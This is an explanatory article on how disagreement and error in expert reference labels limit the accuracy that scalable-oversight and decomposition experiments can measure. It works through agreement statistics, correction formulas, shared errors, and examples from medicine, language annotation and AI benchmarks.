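# Expert Disagreement as a Limit on Measurable Accuracy in Oversight Experiments

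## How oversight experiments use expert answers to score decomposition

Scalable oversight is the problem of checking work that the checkers could not easily do themselves. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence, where the work might be a long proof, a summary of two hundred papers or a large change to a program. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces one definition to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who wanted to make good use of limited human oversight when training a model. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focused on the supervisors' ability rather than their time, and used the term for supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Researchers have proposed several methods, but the 2026 paper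 found no documented case of a frontier AI lab using one in production, so for now the evidence on whether they work comes from experiments.

A decomposition scheme is any procedure that breaks a hard question into smaller steps, has people or models do the steps, and combines the results into one answer. The most ambitious version is called factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the research organisation Ought, explains it with a thought experiment. With 15 minutes and a computer, you can answer many questions, but probably not one about a field of physics you have never heard of. Now suppose you can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive at once, and that every copy has 100 assistants of its own. The thought experiment is to work out which questions you still couldn't answer.

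Factored cognition experiments test whether many small pieces of work, each done by someone who sees little beyond that piece, add up to a good answer. They limit what each worker sees because, if every worker could read everything, a good result might only show that one of them could answer the question alone.

### From question to score

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of roughly this kind in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. One of their questions is a multiple-choice item about a short story several thousand words long. A language model, GPT-5-mini, splits the question into subtasks, answers each one and gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is below 0.8, a participant recruited online answers the subtask instead. The participant may also overrule the model on other subtasks. The model then combines the subtask answers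 into a final answer. The researchers compare each final answer with the reference answer and report the share that match as accuracy.

They tried this on the 191 questions where the model's confidence was lowest. Compared with people working unaided, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on short-story questions, 18 on very hard academic questions and 10 on factual questions. It did not rise on three sets about spotting deception, presumably because the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was acting deceptively. The samples are small. The short-story set had about 30 questions, so a gain of 25 points is seven or eight questions at most, and a handful of wrong reference answers could change the result.

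Participants in this experiment saw the whole decomposition, so it was a loose test of factored cognition. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes a stricter set-up, in which a model answers each sub-question in an isolated context and a final step combines the answers. Ought's 2020 experiment was strict in the same way, because it showed human judges only single steps of an argument about a film review. It took as the truth the view of an expert who was at least 90% sure.

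Experts usually enter such experiments at the end. In the design that Bowman and colleagues call "sandwiching", the model is more capable than a typical person at the task but less capable than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then judge how well they did. Bowman and colleagues also allow a cheaper version that replaces the experts with a test that has an existing answer key. This version may still depend on expert judgment, since somebody had to write the key.

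*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that current oversight proposals assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but that experts will still disagree about some subtasks of hard research questions. Splitting a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But experimenters find out whether a scheme has helped by scoring its answers against those of experts, who may disagree too.

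### Where the reference label comes from

A reference label is the answer that an experiment scores against. It can come from a checkable fact, from an outcome that arrives later, or from an expert judgment.

Anyone with the training and enough time could settle a claim about a research literature, such as "no randomised trial published before 2020 found that this drug shortens hospital stays", by finding and reading the trials. But Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), who studied claims of this sort in AI-written research reports in *DeepFact*, note that verifying a single claim can take hours and a report may contain hundreds. So an experimenter asks a specialist to judge the claim in the time available, and uses the specialist's answer as the label.

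The second example is a forecast of whether the central bank will cut interest rates at its March meeting. The decision in March supplies the label, and anyone can read it without expertise. The experimenter has to wait for that label, though, and needs many forecasts before the score means much, because a poorly reasoned forecast can come true by luck. For research questions, Bowkis and colleagues suggest avoiding the wait by using problems that researchers solved after the model's training data end, so that the answer already exists but the model has not seen it.

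Third, a company has two versions of a checkout page and wants to know which will do better. If it can show both to customers for a month, the question is a forecast like the one about interest rates. Often it can't, or the experimenter needs a label today, so a few people who have launched many such pages pick a version, and their pick becomes the label. From here on, "expert panel" means the experts whose judgments decide which answers count as correct.

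As the checkout page shows, the source of a label depends partly on budget and patience. An experimenter who doesn't want to wait for March could score the interest-rate forecast against what a panel of economists expects, but the score would then measure agreement with the panel rather than the forecast's accuracy.

### Expert answers as evidence and as definition

In the claim about drug trials, the trials had either found shorter stays or not before anyone convened a panel. The panel's answer may be very good evidence of what they found, but a scheme that disagrees with it can still be right. Whole fields have been wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light was supposed to travel, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would have marked a scheme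 wrong for correctly denying that the aether existed.

If the question about the checkout page were instead "which version would experienced designers prefer?", the designers' answer would define what counts as correct, because there would be no further fact for them to be wrong about. A scheme that picked the other version would be wrong, however good its reasons, and no scheme could be more accurate than the panel.

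Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, make a related distinction in the study of language. They say a medical condition presumably has a true label even when it is very hard to diagnose, but for some borderline cases in linguistics, such as whether a phrase counts as a metaphor, the correct label "cannot be determined under the current theory". They would exclude such cases from any test that compares algorithms. Excluding them seems right when experts are meant to report a fact and the concept isn't yet precise enough for there to be one, but it would be too strict when the experts' preference is itself of interest.

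If "correct" means what most experienced designers would say, three designers are only a sample, and their answer is evidence of the correct one. Because the three may disagree with the majority of the profession, a scheme could be more accurate than they are. It still could not be more accurate than the majority, whose answer is correct by definition.

Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision the model can receive. This is a reasonable working assumption for choosing tasks, because the design depends on the experts knowing more than the participants. But it is easy to carry the assumption over into scoring without noticing, and the score then can't credit a participant who is right where the expert is wrong, even on questions of fact.

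### True, measured and label accuracy

When expert answers are evidence, an experiment involves three different accuracies:

- True accuracy, *a*, is the share of questions on which the scheme's answer is in fact correct.
- Measured accuracy, *m*, is the share on which its answer matches the reference label.
- Label accuracy, *q*, is the share on which the reference label is in fact correct.

Experimenters report measured accuracy, *m*, but readers want to know true accuracy, *a*. Huang and colleagues are unusually explicit about the difference. They define the conventional score as the share of claims on which a verifier's answer equals the expert's label, which stands in for a true label that nobody observes. A scheme that made no errors would have a measured accuracy of exactly *q*, the share of expert labels that are correct, so *q* acts as an accuracy ceiling. Where the panel defines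 correctness, *q* is 1 and *m* equals *a*.

Measuring *q* takes extra work. Huang and colleagues did it by hiding questions with independently established answers among the rest. They made some by planting an error in a real sentence and others by picking narrow claims they could verify against a citation. Specialists with doctoral-level training, working alone on reports in their own fields, got 60.8% of these items right. That is surprisingly low, but it depends on the mix of items. About four in five hidden items were false, so the figure mostly reflects how often specialists miss planted errors. Only 27% of the ordinary claims in the benchmark's test set were unsupported according to the final labels, so *q* could be quite different for those claims.

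Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, admitted a dataset only if its labels were at least 90% accurate and backed by experts or a curated answer key. This sensible rule still allows one label in ten to be wrong. When they tried a decomposition method on the resulting questions, three-person committees were 64.5% accurate, compared with 62.5% for unaided committees. The difference could well be real, since both sets of answers were scored against the same labels, but it is much smaller than the label error the rule permits.

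### Measuring agreement between experts

When researchers have no known-answer items, they tend to report how much their experts agree. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, *A*, the share of questions on which two experts, judging independently, give the same answer. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two veterinary eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each eye was sound enough for the dog to breed.

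| Left eyes, real data | Examiner 2: yes | Examiner 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1: yes | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Examiner 1: no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

The examiners agreed on 52 + 1 = 53 eyes out of 60, so *A* is 0.883, or 88%. Yet two people who both say "yes" nearly every time will agree a lot even if neither looks at the dog. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *E* be the agreement to expect if each examiner kept the same overall proportions of "yes" and "no" but handed them out without regard to the eye. Then

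κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Examiner 1 said "yes" to 58 of 60 eyes and examiner 2 to 53, so the chance of two "yes" answers is 58/60 × 53/60 = 0.854. The chance of two "no" answers is 2/60 × 7/60 = 0.004. *E* is the sum of these, 0.858, so κ = (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or about 0.18. By the usual verbal scales, this is slight or poor agreement.

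Kowalska and colleagues then made up a second dataset. They left the seven disagreements alone and balanced the agreed answers:

| Left eyes, simulated data | Examiner 2: yes | Examiner 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1: yes | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| Examiner 1: no | 1 | 26 | 27 |
| Total | 28 | 32 | 60 |

*A* is still 88%. Now *E* is only 0.497, and kappa comes out at 0.77.

The kappa of 0.18 is partly an artefact of lopsided data. In the real table, at least one examiner failed each of eight eyes, but both failed only one of them. If the examination is meant to find bad eyes, the low kappa correctly signals a disagreement that the 88% agreement hides. Neither figure is much use without the table, or at least without the other figure.

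Kappa in this form handles two raters and unordered categories. A variant, Fleiss' kappa, handles more raters. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing answers, and with ordered scales on which small disagreements should count for less than large ones. If two economists put the chance of a rate cut at 70% and 75%, alpha can treat them as nearly agreeing. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) uses alpha for this sort of reason, with ten people rating the truthfulness of each statement on an ordered scale. For the dogs, alpha is 0.17 in the real table and 0.77 in the simulated one, so a common answer affects alpha too.

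The same effect appears in studies of AI. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a yes-or-no question to which annotators answered "yes" only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.846 on the same answers. When annotators chose between two options, much as the panel does with the checkout page, pairs of them agreed 72.1% of the time and kappa was 0.421. Because safety labels are often lopsided, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and the plain agreement rate together, which is probably the best practice.

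*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, warns against reading any of them as an absolute measure of label quality. The formulas don't include the true answer, so if both examiners passed a dog whose eye was severely affected, that eye is still among the 52.

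## How errors in expert labels limit measured accuracy

Suppose a decomposition scheme answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given claim about a set of drug trials is true. It gets 95% of them right, and 90% of the panel's labels are right. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that the scheme is no more and no less likely to slip on the questions the panel got wrong. The questions then divide up like this:

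| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Scheme wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The scheme's answer matches the label on the 855 questions where both are correct and the 5 where both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Its score is therefore 86%, and 95 of the 140 answers that the experiment marks as errors are correct.

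Written with the symbols for true accuracy (*a*), label accuracy (*q*) and measured accuracy (*m*), this is

*m* = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

For a scheme with no errors, *a* is 1 and the formula reduces to *m* = *q*, which is 90% here. Rearranging the formula as *m* = (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*a* also shows that each extra point of true accuracy adds only 2*q* − 1 points to the score, or 0.8 of a point when *q* is 0.90. A scheme with a true accuracy of 95% would therefore score 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 85% would score 78%, which reduces a ten-point difference to eight points.

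Systems that are more accurate than their labels are not new. Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, noted that the best spam filters made fewer errors than there were in labels from user feedback, even when the filters had learned from those labels. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, calculated that a hypothetical classifier that is right 99% of the time would score 74% against the labels of a typical rater, if that rater mislabels 20% of the positive items and 30% of the negative ones.

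### Detecting a difference between two schemes

Most oversight experiments compare schemes, so label errors probably do more harm by shrinking the differences between schemes than by lowering their scores. The number of questions needed to tell a real difference from chance grows as the inverse square of the difference. If label errors multiply the difference by 2*q* − 1, the experimenter needs roughly 1/(2*q* − 1)² times as many questions.

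| Label accuracy (*q*) | A true 10-point gap appears as | Questions needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9 points | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 8 points | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 6 points | 2.8 times |
| 70% | 4 points | 6.3 times |
| 60% | 2 points | 25 times |

These multiples apply when both schemes answer the same questions. When the schemes disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them matches the label, even if the label is wrong. Label errors therefore shrink the average difference in measured accuracy but barely change the random variation around it.

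If each scheme gets its own set of questions, label errors also add random variation. The number of questions needed can be calculated from a variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 95% and 85% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 140 questions per scheme with perfect labels and about 360 with labels that are 90% accurate. This is 2.6 times as many, compared with 1.6 times without the added variation.

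The bottom rows of the table are plausible. Huang and colleagues found that specialists were 60.8% accurate on hidden items with known answers. If specialists were equally accurate on ordinary claims, a ten-point gap would be measured as about two points, and detecting it would take around 21 times as many questions as with error-free labels.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) illustrates how much faulty marking can shrink the measured gap between models. On the physics questions in HLE, an expert-written benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 47.28% and Fable 5 scored 47.03%, a gap of 0.25 points. After an expert audit, they scored 78.66% and 75.65%, a gap of about three points. The study's repairs included dropping flawed questions and correcting the grading, so the formula for wrong labels can't account for the whole change.

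### Several answer options

On a multiple-choice question, the scheme and the panel can both be wrong and still disagree. Let *c* be the chance that their answers coincide when both are wrong. Then

*m* = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)*c*

For yes-or-no questions, *c* is 1. If a question has *k* options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the *k* − 1 wrong ones, *c* is 1/(*k* − 1), and differences between schemes are multiplied by (*kq* − 1)/(*k* − 1). With four options and *q* = 0.90, that factor is 0.87, so true accuracies of 95% and 85% are measured as 85.7% and 77%. For free-text answers, *c* may be close to 0, and differences are then multiplied by about *q*. A scheme with no errors scores *q* in every case.

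More options therefore preserve the gap somewhat better, but wrong answers are rarely spread evenly across them. A well-written multiple-choice question usually has one tempting wrong option, and if the scheme and the expert both tend to choose it when they are wrong, *c* moves back towards 1.

### Working back from the score to true accuracy

If *q* is known and the errors are independent, the yes-or-no formula can be solved for true accuracy:

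*a* = (*m* + *q* − 1) / (2*q* − 1)

A score of 86% against labels that are 90% accurate gives 0.76/0.80, which is the 95% we started with.

Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, used the same two assumptions to calculate how many imperfectly labelled test items are worth one perfectly labelled item. With *q* = 0.90, the answer is about four when the scheme being measured has a true accuracy of 95%, and about two when it has a true accuracy of 85%. Imperfect labels therefore seem better value if an expert's quick judgment costs a tenth as much as settling the question properly.

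Epidemiologists have used a more general version of the correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models that mark other models' answers, with separate error rates for rejecting correct answers and accepting incorrect ones. A marker that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones overstates the accuracy of any scheme whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for any scheme above 75%. When the two error rates are equal, as in the simple formula, this threshold is 50%.

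Correcting for errors in expert labels can change a practical decision. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) re-analysed data from doctors who had compared a cell test for precancerous lesions with biopsies. When biopsies were treated as always correct, the test appeared to catch 65% of cases. But biopsies catch only about 74% of cases and correctly clear about 91% of people without the condition. Accounting for these errors raised the estimate for the cell test to 89%.

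An error in *q* causes an error in the corrected accuracy, though. Suppose experts got 90 of 100 known-answer items right. Their real accuracy could easily be 87% or 93%, and a measured score of 86% would imply a true accuracy of 98.6% or 91.9%, respectively. The correction also becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. At *q* = 0.60 the denominator is 0.2, so a two-point change in the score moves the estimate by ten points.

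The same paper notes that reusing one calibration for several models assumes that the marker's error rates stay the same from model to model. *q* can't depend on the scheme if experts fix their labels before seeing any answers. But if they mark each answer after reading it, a scheme that produces fluent answers may get more undeserved passes than one that produces clumsy answers.

The estimate of a scheme's true accuracy can exceed 100%. For example, a score of 94% against labels that are 90% accurate gives 0.84/0.80, or 105%. If errors are independent, no scheme's expected score can be higher than the label accuracy, *q*, so a score above *q* needs an explanation. The high score may be due to luck, which is plausible with 50 questions and much less so with 5,000, or the experimenter may have set *q* too low. If neither is true, the scheme and the panel must share errors.

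In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) sets a rule for classifiers that beat their estimated accuracy ceiling by more than the margin of error. Inoshita treats such a result as a warning of an underestimated ceiling, leaked test labels or mismatched scoring, not as superhuman performance. Caution about the ceiling is warranted because, with only about three annotators per text, Inoshita's estimates of the lowest achievable error on a seven-emotion task ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method.

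Lee and colleagues truncate their confidence intervals at 0 and 1. This is sensible if the aim is a usable estimate, but a value outside that range is a warning sign, so it would be better to report the untruncated intervals too.

### When the scheme and the panel share errors

Resnick and colleagues argue that assuming independence is generally unsafe, because programs may rely on different features from people or process them differently. In a decomposition experiment, errors could easily overlap. For example, if a widely read review misreports a trial, a specialist who remembers the review and a model trained on it will tend to give the same wrong answer.

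Let *x* be the share of all questions on which the scheme matches a wrong label. On yes-or-no questions, the scheme is right on the rest of the wrongly labelled questions, which make up 1 − *q* − *x* of the total. Its other correct answers, *a* − (1 − *q* − *x*), match correct labels. Adding the two kinds of match gives

*m* = *a* + *q* − 1 + 2*x*

Independence amounts to assuming that *x* is (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). Without that assumption, the score and the label accuracy don't determine *x*, but they do limit it. It can't be more than 1 − *q*, because there are no more wrong labels to match. It also can't be less than 0, or less than *m* − *q*, because the scheme can match at most *q* correct labels. Putting these limits into the equation gives the range of true accuracy consistent with a score:

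*m* + *q* − 1 ≤ *a* ≤ 1 − |*m* − *q*|

The range holds for any number of answer options, as long as *m* and *q* add up to at least 1, which they nearly always do in practice.

Resnick and colleagues give an example in which 90% of the labels are correct and a classifier agrees with 90% of the labels. The classifier could be perfect and disagree only with the wrong labels. Its true accuracy could also be as low as 80%, if it matched every wrong label and got another 10% of the questions wrong. Any figure in between is possible too, and testing on more questions of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

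Better labels would narrow the range of possible true accuracies, which is 2(1 − *q*) wide when the score is below the label accuracy *q*. In *TamilEOT*, Santhoshkumar V (2026) estimated that labels for a system that detects when a Tamil speaker has finished talking were 97.1% accurate. The best model scored 86.13%, so its true accuracy is between 83.2% and 89.0%, however much its errors overlap with the label errors. If the two kinds of error are independent, it is 88.4%. The 97.1% estimate is based on only 197 clips and one listener, but even if it is somewhat off, label errors are clearly not the main problem.

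Shared errors can also put two schemes in the wrong order. Return to the panel whose labels are 90% accurate, and compare a scheme that is 95% accurate and errs independently with one that is 90% accurate and repeats every panel error:

| | True accuracy | Matches a wrong label on | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 95% | 0.5% of questions | 86% |
| Repeats every panel error | 90% | 10% of questions | 100% |

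The worse scheme scores 14 points higher. Correcting the scores makes the comparison more misleading, because the formula assumes that a scheme's errors are independent of the panel's. It gives an accuracy of 112.5% for the scheme that copies the panel's mistakes.

A corrected accuracy of 112.5% is clearly impossible, but a smaller overlap between the scheme's errors and the panel's can inflate the figure while leaving it plausible. By the equation above, the 90%-accurate scheme scores more than 86% once *x* exceeds 3%. This happens if it repeats just over three in ten of the panel's errors, compared with the one in ten expected if the errors were independent. If it repeated four in ten, it would score 88% and its corrected accuracy would be 97.5%.

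Medical researchers know this problem well from evaluating diagnostic tests. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a new test catches 80% of true cases, while the reference test catches half of them and never flags a healthy person. If the two tests miss patients independently, comparing them gives the correct figure of 80% for the new test. If their results among the sick have a correlation of 0.4, the comparison gives 96%. In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, the standard correction for reference test errors worked well when the two tests' errors were independent and failed when the tests were clearly correlated.

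*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports what looks like a real case of an AI model scoring higher by matching wrong labels. Land and Bikel searched seven benchmarks for wrong labels by finding questions on which stronger models were more likely to contradict the label. They then measured how often reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them, agreed with the wrong labels. One highly ranked reward model agreed 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, that difference would add two points to the model's score. The method selects labels that strong models reject, so low agreement is partly built in, which makes the 78% harder to dismiss. Land and Bikel suggest that the model may have trained on overlapping data or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but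 they can't tell which from its answers alone.

A scheme's errors can overlap with errors in the expert labels without a common misconception. Suppose half of a set of claims are true and half false, and experts label 95% of the true ones correctly but only 75% of the false ones. One scheme gets 90% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones right, or 80% overall. Another gets 76% and 90% right, or 83% overall. Within each group, the schemes err independently of the labels. Measured against the expert labels, the first scheme still scores higher, at 73.0% to the second's 71.7%, because it is more accurate on the true claims, where the labels are more reliable.

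*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that, for errors of this kind, a classifier with the highest possible accuracy on the noisy labels also has the highest possible true accuracy, as long as the true answer remains the most common label for each class. This guarantee doesn't extend to comparisons between imperfect classifiers, as the two schemes above show.

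### In what sense label accuracy is a ceiling

If a scheme's errors are independent of the errors in the expert labels, and the labels are right more than half the time, the highest expected score is *q*, the share of labels that are right, which a perfect scheme would get. Without independence, a scheme can score above *q*. For example, one that copies the panel's labels scores 100%.

Compared with a perfect scheme, which scores *q*, an imperfect one gains a point whenever it matches a wrong label and loses a point whenever it misses a correct one. It scores above *q* when the gains outnumber the losses, so on yes-or-no questions more than half of its errors must fall on questions that the panel also got wrong. Raising a scheme's score from just below *q* to well above it therefore means, at least in part, making it reproduce the panel's mistakes. Santhoshkumar V makes much the same point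 about any future score far above 97.1%.

A score below *q* doesn't rule out shared errors either. The 90%-accurate scheme that repeats four in ten of the panel's errors scores 88%, which is below *q* but still higher than the more accurate scheme's score.

As schemes improve, label errors account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. If *q* is 0.90 and errors are independent, a scheme with a true accuracy of 60% is right on about one in seven of the answers marked wrong, while a scheme at 95% is right on about two in three. In the physics study, auditors reviewed 152 cases from three public benchmarks and blamed the benchmark or its grader for 148 of them.

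*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes a field where label errors matter more as models improve. The task is to pick the dictionary sense that a word has in a given sentence. For years the best systems scored between about 79% and 83%, and researchers could reasonably treat the labels as the truth. Leading models now score about 95% on a version of the test set that lexicographers have corrected, and the top three families of models are statistically indistinguishable. A few wrong labels can reverse the order of two top models whose scores differ by a fraction of a point.

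Label error rates well below 10% can still matter. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used datasets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It also found that smaller models may be more useful in practice than larger ones on datasets with many wrong labels, and proposed judging models on correctly labelled test sets.

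### Ratings on a numerical scale

Experts often give a score instead of a yes or no, such as 1 to 5 for the quality of a summary. Researchers then usually report the correlation between the scheme's scores and the experts', and label error limits that correlation too.

The usual starting point, which *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) adapts from classical test theory to human labelling, treats each rating *Y* as a true value *T* plus an error *E*. Suppose the errors are unrelated both to the true values and to the scheme's predictions, *X*. The errors then add nothing to the covariance between *X* and *Y*, but they do widen the spread of *Y*, which is in the denominator of the correlation. The result is

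*r*(*X*, *Y*) = *r*(*X*, *T*) × √*R*

where *R*, the reliability of the ratings, is the variance of *T* divided by the variance of *Y*. A scheme that predicts the true values perfectly has *r*(*X*, *T*) = 1, so its correlation with the ratings is √*R*.

Averaging several ratings raises the limit. If *n* raters err independently, the error variance of their average is 1/*n* of a single rater's, and the true variance stays the same. Writing *R*₁ for the reliability of one rating, the reliability of the average is

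*R*ₙ = *nR*₁ / (1 + (*n* − 1)*R*₁)

This is the Spearman–Brown rule. (Votes on yes-or-no questions follow different arithmetic.)

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies both formulas to a system that predicts from street photographs how safe a place feels. The researchers collected 3,669 ratings of 494 images on a five-point scale. Two people rating the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. To estimate reliability, the researchers repeatedly split each image's raters into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings. The mean correlation was 0.356, and applying the Spearman–Brown rule with *n* = 2 gives a reliability of 0.525 for the full set of raters.

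They also calculated how the highest attainable correlation depends on the number of ratings per image:

| Ratings per image | Highest attainable correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 |
| 10 | 0.780 |
| 20 | 0.870 |

The returns from adding ratings diminish quickly. A limit of 0.366 for one rating implies a reliability of about 0.134, so raising the limit to 0.95 would take about 60 ratings per image.

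As with yes-or-no labels, the limit assumes that the scheme doesn't share the raters' errors, and a scheme that shares them could exceed it. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between raters. This may not matter much for perceived safety, because the target is how people in the area feel on average. But if twenty economists are all too optimistic about the same countries, their average growth forecasts for those countries will be too high.

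Parkinson and colleagues put the limit for their study at 0.737, although the square root of 0.525 is 0.725. Their system's predictions had a correlation of 0.262 with the average ratings, about 36% of the limit. A second version had done 44% better on a separate benchmark, but its correlation with the ratings was no higher, at 0.250. The two versions' predictions had little in common, which the researchers take as a sign that the same outside constraint limited both.

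Disagreement between raters is unlikely to be that constraint, because both versions scored far below the limit. Dividing by 0.725 gives correlations with the true values of 0.36 and 0.34, so the second version seems to have been no better at this task. The likelier cause, which the researchers also mention, is that the benchmark had only 49 images, taken in another country with a different camera set-up.

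## What agreement between experts says about the limit

Few experimenters know what share of their reference labels are right, but most can find out how often their experts agree. The agreement rate is not necessarily the highest accuracy a system can score. If two experts give the same answer to only 80% of questions, a system may still score more than 80%.

If two experts are equally good and err independently, 80% agreement implies a ceiling on measurable accuracy of about 89%, rather than 80%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the ceiling could be well below 80%, and you can't tell this from the agreement rate.

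### Systems that beat the agreement rate

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to find the source of the claim that agreement between annotators limits machine performance in natural language processing. They quote six papers that state it outright, including one that says average agreement figures "should be seen as upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". None of the papers that made the claim cited a source for it, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find one.

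Six papers reported 20 systems that scored above the agreement rate for their task. The median agreement was 0.75, and the median system score was 0.836. The tasks included picking out medical terms in clinical notes and detecting deception in data from real trials.

Twenty counterexamples are more than enough to refute a claim about every system, but some of the comparisons are imprecise because they use different measures. Researchers usually measured the systems with F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of correct items that get flagged. They often measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance. The two measures are nearly equal when annotators mark names in a long text, because annotators would almost never mark the same words by accident. On a yes-or-no question such as whether a witness is lying, the measures differ, and a system's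 F1 could easily exceed the annotators' kappa, which was at most 0.20.

Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the results aren't due to chance, because systems scored higher on tasks with higher agreement. This is weak evidence because they had selected systems that beat the agreement rate. If agreement on a task is 0.9, any system they selected must score between 0.9 and 1. A contest on extracting timelines from clinical notes provides stronger evidence. A few systems scored above the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator who settled the final labels, which is close to a like-for-like comparison.

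### Why a model can match an expert better than a colleague does

Five years later, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) still found the claim in university lectures and well-cited papers. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, they used simulations to show why it is wrong.

In the simplest simulation, each item is a number *x* drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. An annotator says "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), so "yes" is more likely than "no" when *x* is positive and almost certain when *x* is large. Two annotators with these same probabilities each label half of 1,000 training items. A logistic regression, a standard model for estimating the probability of a "yes", is fitted to those labels. The model and both annotators then label the same 100 test items.

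Over 100 runs, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, and the model's kappa with the annotators was about 0.35. On F1, the annotators scored 0.58 against each other and the model scored 0.67 against them.

A model can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other. Suppose each annotator independently says "yes" to an item 80% of the time. The probability that they both say "yes" or both say "no" is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A model that has learned that "yes" is more likely, and always says it, agrees with either annotator 80% of the time. Its agreement rate is higher because its answer doesn't vary, while both annotators sometimes depart from the more likely answer.

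Because the simulated annotators are identical, they could also represent one person labeling the test items twice. A model can therefore match a person's answers better than the person's own earlier answers do.

Richie and colleagues then varied four things: how far apart the annotators' thresholds for "yes" were, how consistently they applied them, how much they relied on information the model lacked, and whether the model's own answers were partly random. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. In seven of the eight exceptions, its answers were partly random. In the eighth, the annotators were very consistent, had the same threshold and gave considerable weight to the information the model lacked. The count of 46 is weak evidence of how often real models beat annotators' agreement, because the researchers chose the ranges so that the model would sometimes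 lose.

Larger differences between the annotators widened the model's lead. A model trained on one strict and one lenient annotator learns a threshold between theirs, which is closer to each annotator's threshold than the two are to each other. An experimenter may want this compromise on a question of taste, but on a question of fact it could still be wrong.

### Agreement as a human benchmark

For questions of fact, the agreement rate is the score one expert gets when another expert's answers serve as the labels. A scheme that is more accurate than the experts will score above the agreement rate if its errors are independent of theirs and the experts are right more than half the time.

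*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with physicians at scoring responses to clinical cases. On three of five tasks, the best of three leading models agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with each other (82% against 77%, 91% against 88%, and 68% against 67%). On the other two, the best model agreed with physicians less often than they agreed with each other (87% against 92%, and 84% against 95%). Choosing the best model separately for each task slightly inflates the AI's results.

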